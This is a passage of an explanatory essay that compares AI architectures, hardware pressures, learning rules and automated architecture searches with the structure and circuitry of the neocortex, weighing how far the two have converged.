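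This is probably the closest anyone has come to the self-redesign described in the convergence claim, and the results look less like a cortex than the original transformer did. doubleAI describes many of the new layers as "alien". One calculates gradients of the network's own hidden activity while processing an input. The company argues that gradient descent often produces shortcuts, whereas a program applies the same rule to every input. A digital system can insert an exact program wherever one is useful, which evolution could not do.

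### How independent are these searches?

If AI systems searching for new designs arrive at similar ones, this is only limited evidence that few designs work, because the searches are not very independent of human engineering. ASI-Arch drew on notes from about 100 research papers. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas in the best 105 designs came from, it attributed 49% to those papers, 45% to the system's own experiments and only 7% to original invention.

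Language models also seem to stay close to familiar designs. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of seven AI agents on seven research problems, six of the agents chose one family of architectures for each problem and only refined it. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about a hundred experiments and found that it tended to make small, safe changes. They attribute this mainly to the rule that the agent had to keep or discard each change immediately, but also to its bias towards familiar literature.

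The starting point also mattered in the search by Liu and colleagues. Without the briefings, the agents' best design scored about half as high as CFDN on the combined measure of improvement. The goal mattered too, since a search scored only on word prediction found a design that did better on one prediction test but worse on retrieval and common sense. Each comparison used only one run per condition, so luck may explain some of the difference, but the results give little sign of a single best design that every search finds.

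Language models are trained on text that includes neuroscience, so if one proposed a network with six layers and inhibitory cells, the design might have come from a textbook. If it scored well, such a design would show that cortical structure is useful, but it would not be an independent discovery.

### The designs compared with the neocortex

| Feature of the neocortex | Closest counterpart in ASI-Arch's finalists and CFDN | Match |
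|---|---|---|
| Few neurons are active at once | Gates adjust the paths, but three of the five finalists have features that keep several paths active | No |
| Many short connections and fewer long ones | Separate paths for nearby and distant tokens | Loose |
| Loops within and between areas | Memory that each layer carries from one token to the next | Loose |
| Exchange with a separate memory system, the hippocampus | Two memories with different roles in CFDN | Loose |
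| Six layers with different cells and connections | A stack of similar blocks | No |
| Separate excitatory and inhibitory cells | Ordinary units, whose weights can have either sign | No |
| Maps in which neighbours respond alike | Units without positions | No |

That makes three loose matches and four mismatches, and the matches are weaker than they look. "Nearby" means close together in the text, whereas short connections in the cortex join cells that are physically close. The recurrence runs forward through the text within each layer and has no equivalent of the fibres that carry signals from higher cortical areas back to lower ones. CFDN's two memories sit side by side in the same layer, while the hippocampus is a separate structure from the neocortex, with different wiring.

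Much of what matches the neocortex also predates the searches. DeltaNet and GDN2 already had a recurrent memory and short convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens, and CFDN's extra vector built on earlier work by human researchers. Some of the mismatches are equally uninformative about convergence, because Liu and colleagues did not let the agents change the number of layers.

The scores that guided ASI-Arch and CFDN included no comparison with a brain, so the table is based on descriptions of the designs rather than measurements. At least one automated search has measured brain similarity, and it produced convolutional networks that matched the brain even with random weights, but it selected for that similarity directly. A better test would take few resources, because Xu and colleagues have released all 105 of their designs. Somebody could train them on the same text and measure how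 well each predicts brain recordings from people listening to stories. If a search for performance leads to more brain-like designs, the later and better ones should predict the recordings more accurately than DeltaNet does. This would test only representation, since the networks have no layout to compare with the brain's.

The language model GPT-6 Astra can propose a new architecture, check the mathematics, write the code and interpret the results. Such models are usually based on the transformer, which has no cortical maps and no division into excitatory and inhibitory cells. Their ability to do research suggests that planning and abstract reasoning do not require these features of the cortex.

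### What the hardware rewards

Architecture searches usually look for the lowest loss that a given amount of computation can buy. Liu and colleagues made this explicit by giving every design the same total number of arithmetic operations, $C$. A design that needs $F$ operations per token could therefore train on only

$$T = \frac{C}{F}$$

tokens. The simplest design in their comparison needed 1.04 billion operations per token and trained on 15 billion tokens. GDN2 needed 1.15 billion, so it got 13.5 billion tokens. Its extra machinery had to be useful enough to make up for losing a tenth of the training data. Liu and colleagues also rejected any design that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2.

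Other searches apply similar pressure. The instructions to the designer agent in *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) include limits on the number of weights and on the device, and those in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) include goals of fast training and fewer operations. ASI-Arch had a looser limit and stopped only runs that were more than twice as slow as DeltaNet. Its finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory.

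AI chips are very fast at multiplying large matrices, but moving data to the place where the multiplication happens is expensive. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, gives the example of Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 50 megabytes in the larger of its fast stores. A big model's weights have to stream through the chip again and again. Operators spread the cost by processing many users' requests together in a batch. With $b$ requests, the energy per token is roughly

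$$E(b) = \frac{mb + k}{b} = m + \frac{k}{b}$$

where $k$ is the cost of loading the weights and $m$ the cost of computing one token. If $k$ is 100 units and $m$ is 1, a single request costs 101 units per token, and a batch of 100 costs only 2 units each.

A brain can't share its costs among a hundred users. It stores its "weights" in the synapses that use them and saves energy by keeping most neurons quiet. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies about $10^{14}$ synapses by an average of 0.7 spikes a second and divides by the brain's 20 watts:

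$$\frac{10^{14} \times 0.7}{20} = 3.5 \times 10^{12} \text{ operations per joule}$$

A higher estimate of the number of synapses makes the figure ten times larger. Most AI chips fall short of even the lower figure, though some that use low-precision numbers reach it. But he estimates that a person's whole brain uses about 6 joules per word when talking, and language models already use less than that with batching. Brains and AI systems save energy in different ways, so pressure for efficiency need not make one more like the other.

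This pressure should favour some features of the neocortex and not others:

- Sparse activation helps when a chip can skip whole blocks of weights, as in a mixture of experts. Silencing scattered units saves little, because the chip usually multiplies by the zeros anyway.
- Sparse wiring like that of the cortex suits these chips badly, because scattered connections mean scattered trips to memory.
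- Recurrence survives if the chip can process many tokens at once during training. Liu and colleagues required every proposal to include a form that allows this, which rules out many kinds of feedback loop that must run one step at a time.
- Repeating one block many times is convenient, though the block need not resemble a cortical circuit.
- Maps and separate cell types bring no saving.

AI systems have also begun to change the hardware. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that can rewrite any program whose results a computer can score automatically. Language models propose changes, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the best versions. AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. It also removed unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips.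 Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers were regularly using the system to design the next generation of these chips. In *ArchAgent* (2026), AlphaEvolve designed rules for which data a processor should keep in its fast memory, scored mainly by how many instructions the processor completed per cycle.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) argues that full self-improvement will require both hardware and software to improve themselves. But so far, AI-driven changes to hardware make chips better at what they already do. Faster matrix multiplication further favours architectures that rely on it, so the loop between AI and hardware may well lead away from cortical circuits.

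#### Would brain-inspired chips change the answer?

Neuromorphic chips borrow more directly from the brain. Olin-Ammentorp thinks the most promising ideas from biology are dense, inexpensive memory combined with the processor, and on-device learning, rather than more efficient multiplication. On such a chip, sending a signal to a neighbour could use much less energy than sending it across the chip, and an inactive unit might use hardly any power. A search that included energy use in its score would then tend to favour sparse activity and short connections.

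Topographic maps might then emerge, since spatial penalties produced them in the TDANN and TopoLM, and distance on the chip would replace those artificial penalties with a physical one. But this would work only if each unit stayed in one place on the chip and the training or search took distance into account. Even then, the chip, unlike the neocortex, would not have to grow from an embryo or fit its wiring instructions into a genome, and its designers could still let one unit both excite and inhibit others.

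If such a network developed cortical maps, it would be good evidence that physical constraints can produce them. It would be weaker evidence that AI tends towards the organisation of the neocortex by itself, since engineers would have had to choose a chip that shares the brain's constraints.

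## Circuits and learning rules: what has and has not converged

The transformer's parts look nothing like cortical tissue, but some researchers think each part does the same job as certain cells and connections in the neocortex.

Each block of a transformer has two main steps. If $h$ is a token's activity as it enters the block, the block computes

$$h' = h + \text{attention}(h, \text{other tokens}), \qquad h'' = h' + F(h')$$

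$F$ is the feedforward layer, the ordinary layer of units that follows attention. The plain $h$ and $h'$ in the sums are residual connections, which carry the earlier activity forward unchanged, so each step only has to compute a correction. Another operation, normalisation, keeps the numbers within a steady range.

### Mumford's case for convergence

The mathematician David Mumford (2020) argued in *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* that language software had become more like the brain in several ways.

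One point of convergence was the use of distributed codes. Early recordings from V1 suggested that every neuron had its own preferred stimulus, and some researchers imagined a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother. Recordings from V4 and IT cortex instead pointed to codes spread over large populations of cells. Language software made a similar shift in 2013 with word2vec, a Google program that represents each word as a long list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that often occur together.

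Mumford's next argument concerned context. Attention multiplies the activity of one token by that of another, which a plain weighted sum can't do. About two thirds of cortical neurons are pyramidal cells, large excitatory cells with up to 30,000 synapses each in humans. They too do more than add up their inputs. Some receptors on their dendrites (the branches that receive input) respond when a signal arrives at a stretch of dendrite that is already active. Mumford suggested that this could let neighbouring synapses compute something like a product of two signals.

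He also pointed out that both the cortex and gradient descent work at very different scales. A mouse has about 13 million cortical neurons and a human has about 16 billion, but their cortices have nearly the same layers and cell types. Gradient descent can train a demonstration network with 12 weights or GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion.

The argument from distributed codes is sound, but it is about representation. The argument from scale is the weakest, because many designs, including memory chips, scale well by repetition. Only the argument from context is about circuitry, and Mumford acknowledged that neuroscientists had no agreed model of what dendrites compute.

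He thought brains and computers would never converge in how they send signals. Neurons send trains of identical pulses, whose exact timing may matter, while computers pass numbers. He also expected general AI to need feedback from higher levels to lower ones. Language models have since become very capable without it. Each token they produce does become part of their next input, but this loop runs through the text rather than through connections from higher layers to lower ones.

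### How a cortical circuit might compute attention

More recent proposals assign the parts of a transformer to particular cortical layers. König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, treat a cortical column as the counterpart of a token and suggest these matches:

| Part of a transformer | Proposed counterpart in the cortex |
|---|---|
| Input | Signals from the thalamus to layer 4 |
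| Values | The route from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 |
| Keys | Sideways connections between columns in layers 2 and 3 |
| Queries | Feedback from higher areas, which ends in layer 1 |
| Match between query and key | Dendrites that respond strongly when two inputs coincide |
| Feedforward layer | Further processing within a column |
| Residual connection | Activity that persists through loops |
| Normalisation | Inhibitory cells that adjust the overall level of activity |

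König and Negrello offer this as a hypothesis and list where it breaks down. A transformer block runs once per pass, whereas a column keeps exchanging signals with its neighbours and with higher areas. The thalamus also supplies only 10% to 15% of the synapses on the cortical cells it contacts, so most of their input comes from within the cortex. The hypothesis makes testable predictions, for example that neurons in one column should respond similarly to simple stimuli but differently when the surroundings matter, because each group of cells would draw on a different part of the context.

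Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, worked out a circuit in more detail. Pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 multiply a key by a query, and their combined activity then scales the value carried by cells in layer 5. For token $i$, the result is

$$\tilde v_i = \sum_j \frac{\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_i)}{Z_i}\, v_j$$

where $\phi$ keeps the numbers positive and $Z_i$ is the sum of all the matches for that token. If two tokens have matches of 5 and 15, their values get weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Inhibitory cells would do the division. Granier and Senn chose this formula because the usual softmax looked hard for neurons to compute. It is a form of linear attention, which engineers adopted for a different reason, to save computation.

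The circuit needs a small group of cells for every pair of tokens. That suits the part of a rodent's cortex that handles its whiskers, which has 33 clusters, each with room for about 33 such groups. But at 100 neurons per group, a text of 100,000 tokens would need $100 \times 100{,}000^2 = 10^{12}$ neurons, about 60 times as many as the human cortex has. Transformers can handle texts of that length, so even if the cortex computes attention this way, it must deal with long stretches of experience differently.

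These proposals also disagree. König and Negrello place queries on the outermost dendrites of pyramidal cells and keys on the inner ones, while Granier and Senn do the reverse. Transformers run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. A head corresponds to a group of cells within a column in one proposal and to a whole cortical area in the other. *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (2026) derives attention-like weights from astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that help regulate synapses. If the anatomy allows so many mappings, it is only weak evidence for any of them. Still, nobody copied attention from a cortical circuit, so it would be a striking case of convergence if recordings confirmed one of these proposals.

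### Differences inside a single cell

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (April 2025) presents the case against a close resemblance between artificial networks and the brain. Neurons differ greatly in shape, the chemicals they release and how they signal. Some of those chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread over wide regions and change how whole networks behave for seconds or minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told the magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network".

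An artificial network needs five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of one biological neuron. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) contrasts the cortex, where much of the complexity lies within single cells, with transformers, where it comes from interactions between simple units.

But this difference doesn't show that machines lack anything they need. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* that if a small artificial network can imitate a neuron with all its dendrites, then a large enough network of simple units can presumably compute whatever such neurons can. They argue that dendrites are instead necessary because they allow the brain to learn.

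### Recurrence and feedback

Loops are a good test of whether cortical circuitry is necessary, because they occur throughout the cortex and engineers can add them to artificial networks or remove them. In 2019 neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for images that a brain might need loops to recognise. They showed 1,320 pictures to people, monkeys and AlexNet, a network that passes signals in one direction only. The primates did much better than AlexNet on 266 pictures and about as well as it did on another 149.

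The team then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys. Signals reached IT cortex equally fast for both sets, but the object could be identified from the activity there after about 145 milliseconds for the hard pictures and 115 for the others. One-way networks explained about half the variance in the first part of the response, but less than a fifth between 150 and 200 milliseconds. The 30-millisecond delay suggests that the brain was running the signal through its loops, although the timing alone doesn't show which ones.

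Very deep one-way networks and shallower networks with loops both predicted the late responses better. This makes sense, because running one layer five times is like running a stack of five layers with the same weights. Hard pictures seem to require more steps of processing but not necessarily loops, since a brain can get the extra steps by reusing its neurons and an engineer can get them by adding layers.

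Feedback from higher areas may do something that extra layers don't. Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, built networks with four visual areas and three auditory ones. Feedback in these networks could strengthen a unit's activity but not start it. The program multiplied the unit's other input by

$$m = 1 + \max(0,\; W h_{\text{higher}} + b)$$

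where $h_{\text{higher}}$ is the activity of the higher area. If the other input is 2 and the feedback term is 0.5, the result is 3. If the other input is zero, it stays zero.

In the "brainlike" network, visual areas sent forward connections to auditory areas and received feedback from them. A second network reversed this, and in three others the direction of each connection was chosen at random. The team trained all five by backpropagation to identify handwritten or spoken digits, sometimes with a helpful clue from the other sense and sometimes with a misleading one.

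When an ambiguous picture came with a sound that didn't match it, the brainlike network's responses followed the picture from the start of training, while the other networks' did so only later. People have a similar bias towards vision. In the brainlike network, the visual areas specialised mostly in distinguishing pictures and the auditory areas mostly in distinguishing sounds, but in one of the random networks the area labelled V2 became auditory.

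Tugsbayar and colleagues built in the areas, the loops within them, the direction of every connection and the way feedback worked. The bias and the specialisation emerged from training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback affects what a network learns, but not that learning produces feedback. Training for accuracy would also do little to favour feedback, because networks with only forward connections between areas were about as accurate as the brainlike one in its best form. When all the networks had to switch between tasks, the brainlike one learned to ignore distracting sounds faster than the others, but was slower to learn to ignore distracting pictures.

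The match with people is also only qualitative, because the team made no comparison with brain recordings. They inferred the direction of the connections between vision and hearing from the thickness of cortical layers, not from traced fibres. The *eLife* assessment of Tugsbayar and colleagues rates the evidence as "solid" but finds only partial support for a general framework that predicts behaviour.

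### Why backpropagation is hard for a brain

All these networks, with loops or without, learned by backpropagation. To train a unit in the middle of a network, backpropagation first computes its share of the error:

$$e_i = f'(u_i)\sum_j w_{ji}\, e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the error of a unit $j$ in the next layer, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $f'(u_i)$ is the slope of unit $i$'s response. If that slope is 1 and unit $i$ has outgoing weights of 2 and −1 to units with errors of 0.5 and 0.3, its error is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.3 = 0.7$.

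A computer can look up the weights of 2 and −1. In a brain, those weights are the strengths of synapses on other cells. Synapses generally carry signals one way, so the error would have to return along separate connections whose strengths matched the forward ones. This is called the weight transport problem. Cortical neurons are connected in both directions more often than chance predicts, but *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that some connections have no return connection, and that where one exists, the two don't precisely match in strength or sign.

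Timing is another problem for backpropagation. The error becomes available only after a signal has crossed the whole network, when the early cells may already be responding to something else. In a network with loops, backpropagation also has to replay the activity in reverse order. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) adds that backpropagation separates learning from use, which a brain probably doesn't do.

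### Learning from local signals

A biologically plausible rule should use only signals available at the synapse. The simplest is Hebb's, which strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides are active together. It can store memories and form maps, but it cannot correct an error at the far end of a long chain of cells. A third signal, such as a chemical released after a reward, helps somewhat, but these chemicals spread slowly and reach many cells at once, so they can't indicate which cell should change or how.

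Other rules also send errors back but don't require matching weights. Feedback alignment sends them through fixed random connections. If those connections had weights of 1 and 0.5 in the example above, the unit would receive an error of 0.65 instead of 0.7. Random connections can give badly wrong feedback at first, but the forward weights tend to adjust during training until the feedback becomes useful. Another rule, error diffusion, uses separate populations for positive and negative signals, which is closer to the cortex's separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) describes it as avoiding both weight transport and random feedback.

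Von Hünerbein and colleagues favour rules that use dendrites. A neuron with a separate dendritic compartment can hold two signals at once, and the difference between them can serve as an error. In a model that Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn published in 2014, the dendrite predicts how strongly the cell body will fire, while a teaching signal pushes the cell body towards the right answer. Each synapse on the dendrite changes by

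$$\Delta w = \eta\,(r_{\text{body}} - r_{\text{predicted}})\, r_{\text{input}}$$

where each $r$ is a firing rate and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. If the body fires at 8, the dendrite predicts 5, the input is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.01, the weight grows by 0.06. Once the prediction is right, learning stops. Later models chain such cells together so that errors can pass through several layers. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, for instance, obtains the error in each dendrite by subtracting local inhibition from feedback.

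These rules need teaching signals tailored to individual neurons. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals in mice that learned to control two groups of layer 5 cells, with four or five in each. Because the two groups were intermingled, the same chemical signal would reach both. The team reports neuron-specific teaching signals in the dendrites. This supports the dendritic models but doesn't establish that the cortex approximates backpropagation.

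Engineers have hardly made training more brain-like. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, surveyed many kinds of network and found that designs have diversified, but training at the largest scales still relies on backpropagation and closely related methods. Even spiking networks usually depend on a version of backpropagation. *Diffusing Blame* cites earlier work in which biologically motivated rules generally performed poorly beyond simple tests. Al Mubasher and Awad partly blame AI chips, which are inefficient at scattered local updates.

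#### Different rules, similar results

Two systems can learn by different rules and still acquire similar representations. Suppose the loss is $(w-3)^2$. Gradient descent will bring $w$ to 3, and so will a program that tries small random changes and keeps those that reduce the loss, though more slowly. With millions of weights there are many good solutions, so the rule can affect which one a system finds. But if the data and task leave few good ways to encode the input, systems whose rules reduce the same errors should often learn similar representations.

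Two models that learn in different ways have both produced orderly cortical maps, though both had distance built in. The TDANN of Margalit and colleagues used backpropagation with a spatial penalty. The other model used Urbanczik and Senn's local rule, with nearby cells exciting each other and distant cells inhibiting each other. Good encoding scores, or even matching maps, are therefore poor evidence that the brain learns by backpropagation.

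### Predictive coding from saving energy

In a few experiments, networks trained on a simple goal have developed something like a cortical circuit. Predictive coding is the theory that higher brain areas predict the input to lower ones and inhibit the part they predicted, so that mainly unpredicted input is passed on. In most models of predictive coding, researchers build in separate prediction and error units by hand.

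Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, tried to get the same result without the wiring. Their network had 784 units, one for each pixel of a small picture, and any unit could connect to any other. It saw handwritten digits in numerical order, starting at a random digit and returning to 0 after 9. It had no task except to save energy, by minimising

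$$L = \sum_{t,i} |x_i(t) + s_i(t)|$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the input to unit $i$ from its pixel at time $t$ and $s_i(t)$ is the total signal from other units. If the pixel supplies 0.8 and the other units supply −0.7, the cost is only 0.1.

The network learned to inhibit the shape of the next digit before it appeared, and did so more precisely as the sequence went on. About 17 units became prediction units, mostly at the edges of the picture, where the pixels are nearly always black. Other units responded differently when the wrong digit replaced the expected one, as error units should. With the prediction units disabled, the network could still inhibit a blurred average of all digits but could no longer use the sequence to predict the next one.

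The emergence of prediction is not very surprising, because the loss is lowest when $s_i$ is exactly $-x_i$, and the network has to predict its input to cancel it. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is nearly the same as a loss for prediction errors. The separation into prediction and error units is better evidence, because the loss does not require it. The result also depends on how the researchers define energy, since networks trained to minimise only the units' output used broad, imprecise inhibition instead.

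Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, used more realistic neurons, with spikes and a separate dendrite for feedback. They trained a three-layer network to recognise digits, with an energy term that kept the voltages of each neuron's dendrite and cell body close together. The network could then reconstruct its internal pattern for a digit from feedback alone, and it responded differently to expected and unexpected digits. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.6%. The feedback and the dendrites were part of the design, and the energy term directly rewards agreement between signals from above and below, so here too the predictive-coding behaviour was partly built in.

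Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, report a result that is harder to predict from the loss. They trained a network only to save energy, giving it patches of natural scenes, as if an eye were jumping around a picture, and a copy of each command to move the eye. The network learned to predict and inhibit what the eye would see next. To do this, it learned to convert positions relative to the eye into positions within the picture.

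These experiments suggest that a limit on energy can produce some of the ways the cortex works, much as a limit on distance can produce its maps. But all three networks are small, and ordinary training imposes neither limit.

### Features that training has not produced

No known training run has produced six layers of different cells, spikes, dendrites or a separate relay like the thalamus without researchers building them in. This is weak evidence that such features are useless, because ordinary training changes only the weights and can't turn a unit that outputs a number into one that fires pulses. AI systems that write new architectures as code could add these features, but the designs from ASI-Arch and the search by Liu and colleagues don't have them.

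Separate excitatory and inhibitory units are a fairer test of convergence, since training could in principle give all of a unit's outgoing weights the same sign. Ordinary networks aren't known to separate their units this way. Even the smell network that Wang and colleagues trained developed the fly's wiring only when they ruled out negative weights.

Many of these features have plausible biological causes. A spike regenerates as it travels, so it does not fade along a thin fibre as a graded voltage would. A neuron usually releases the same transmitters at all its synapses, which makes it hard for one cell to excite some targets and inhibit others. The comparison with birds suggests that layers may result from how the tissue grows, and that the thalamus may be inherited from a common ancestor.

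Von Hünerbein and colleagues warn that a feature's presence doesn't prove it has a function. Evolution also produces oddities such as the giraffe's laryngeal nerve, which takes a needlessly long route. Dendrites may well be essential to the brain, but if their main benefit is to let synapses learn from local signals, a computer doesn't need them because it can look up every weight.

Some biological details might still help machines. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who studies neural circuits at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that his team's networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. The work was preliminary, and the team built in the variation by hand. A stronger test would start with flexible units, restrict each connection to local signals, penalise energy use and long connections, and let a search change the units as well as the weights. If separate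 inhibitory cells or dendrite-like compartments then appeared repeatedly, and removing one of these constraints made them disappear, researchers could attribute these structures to that constraint.
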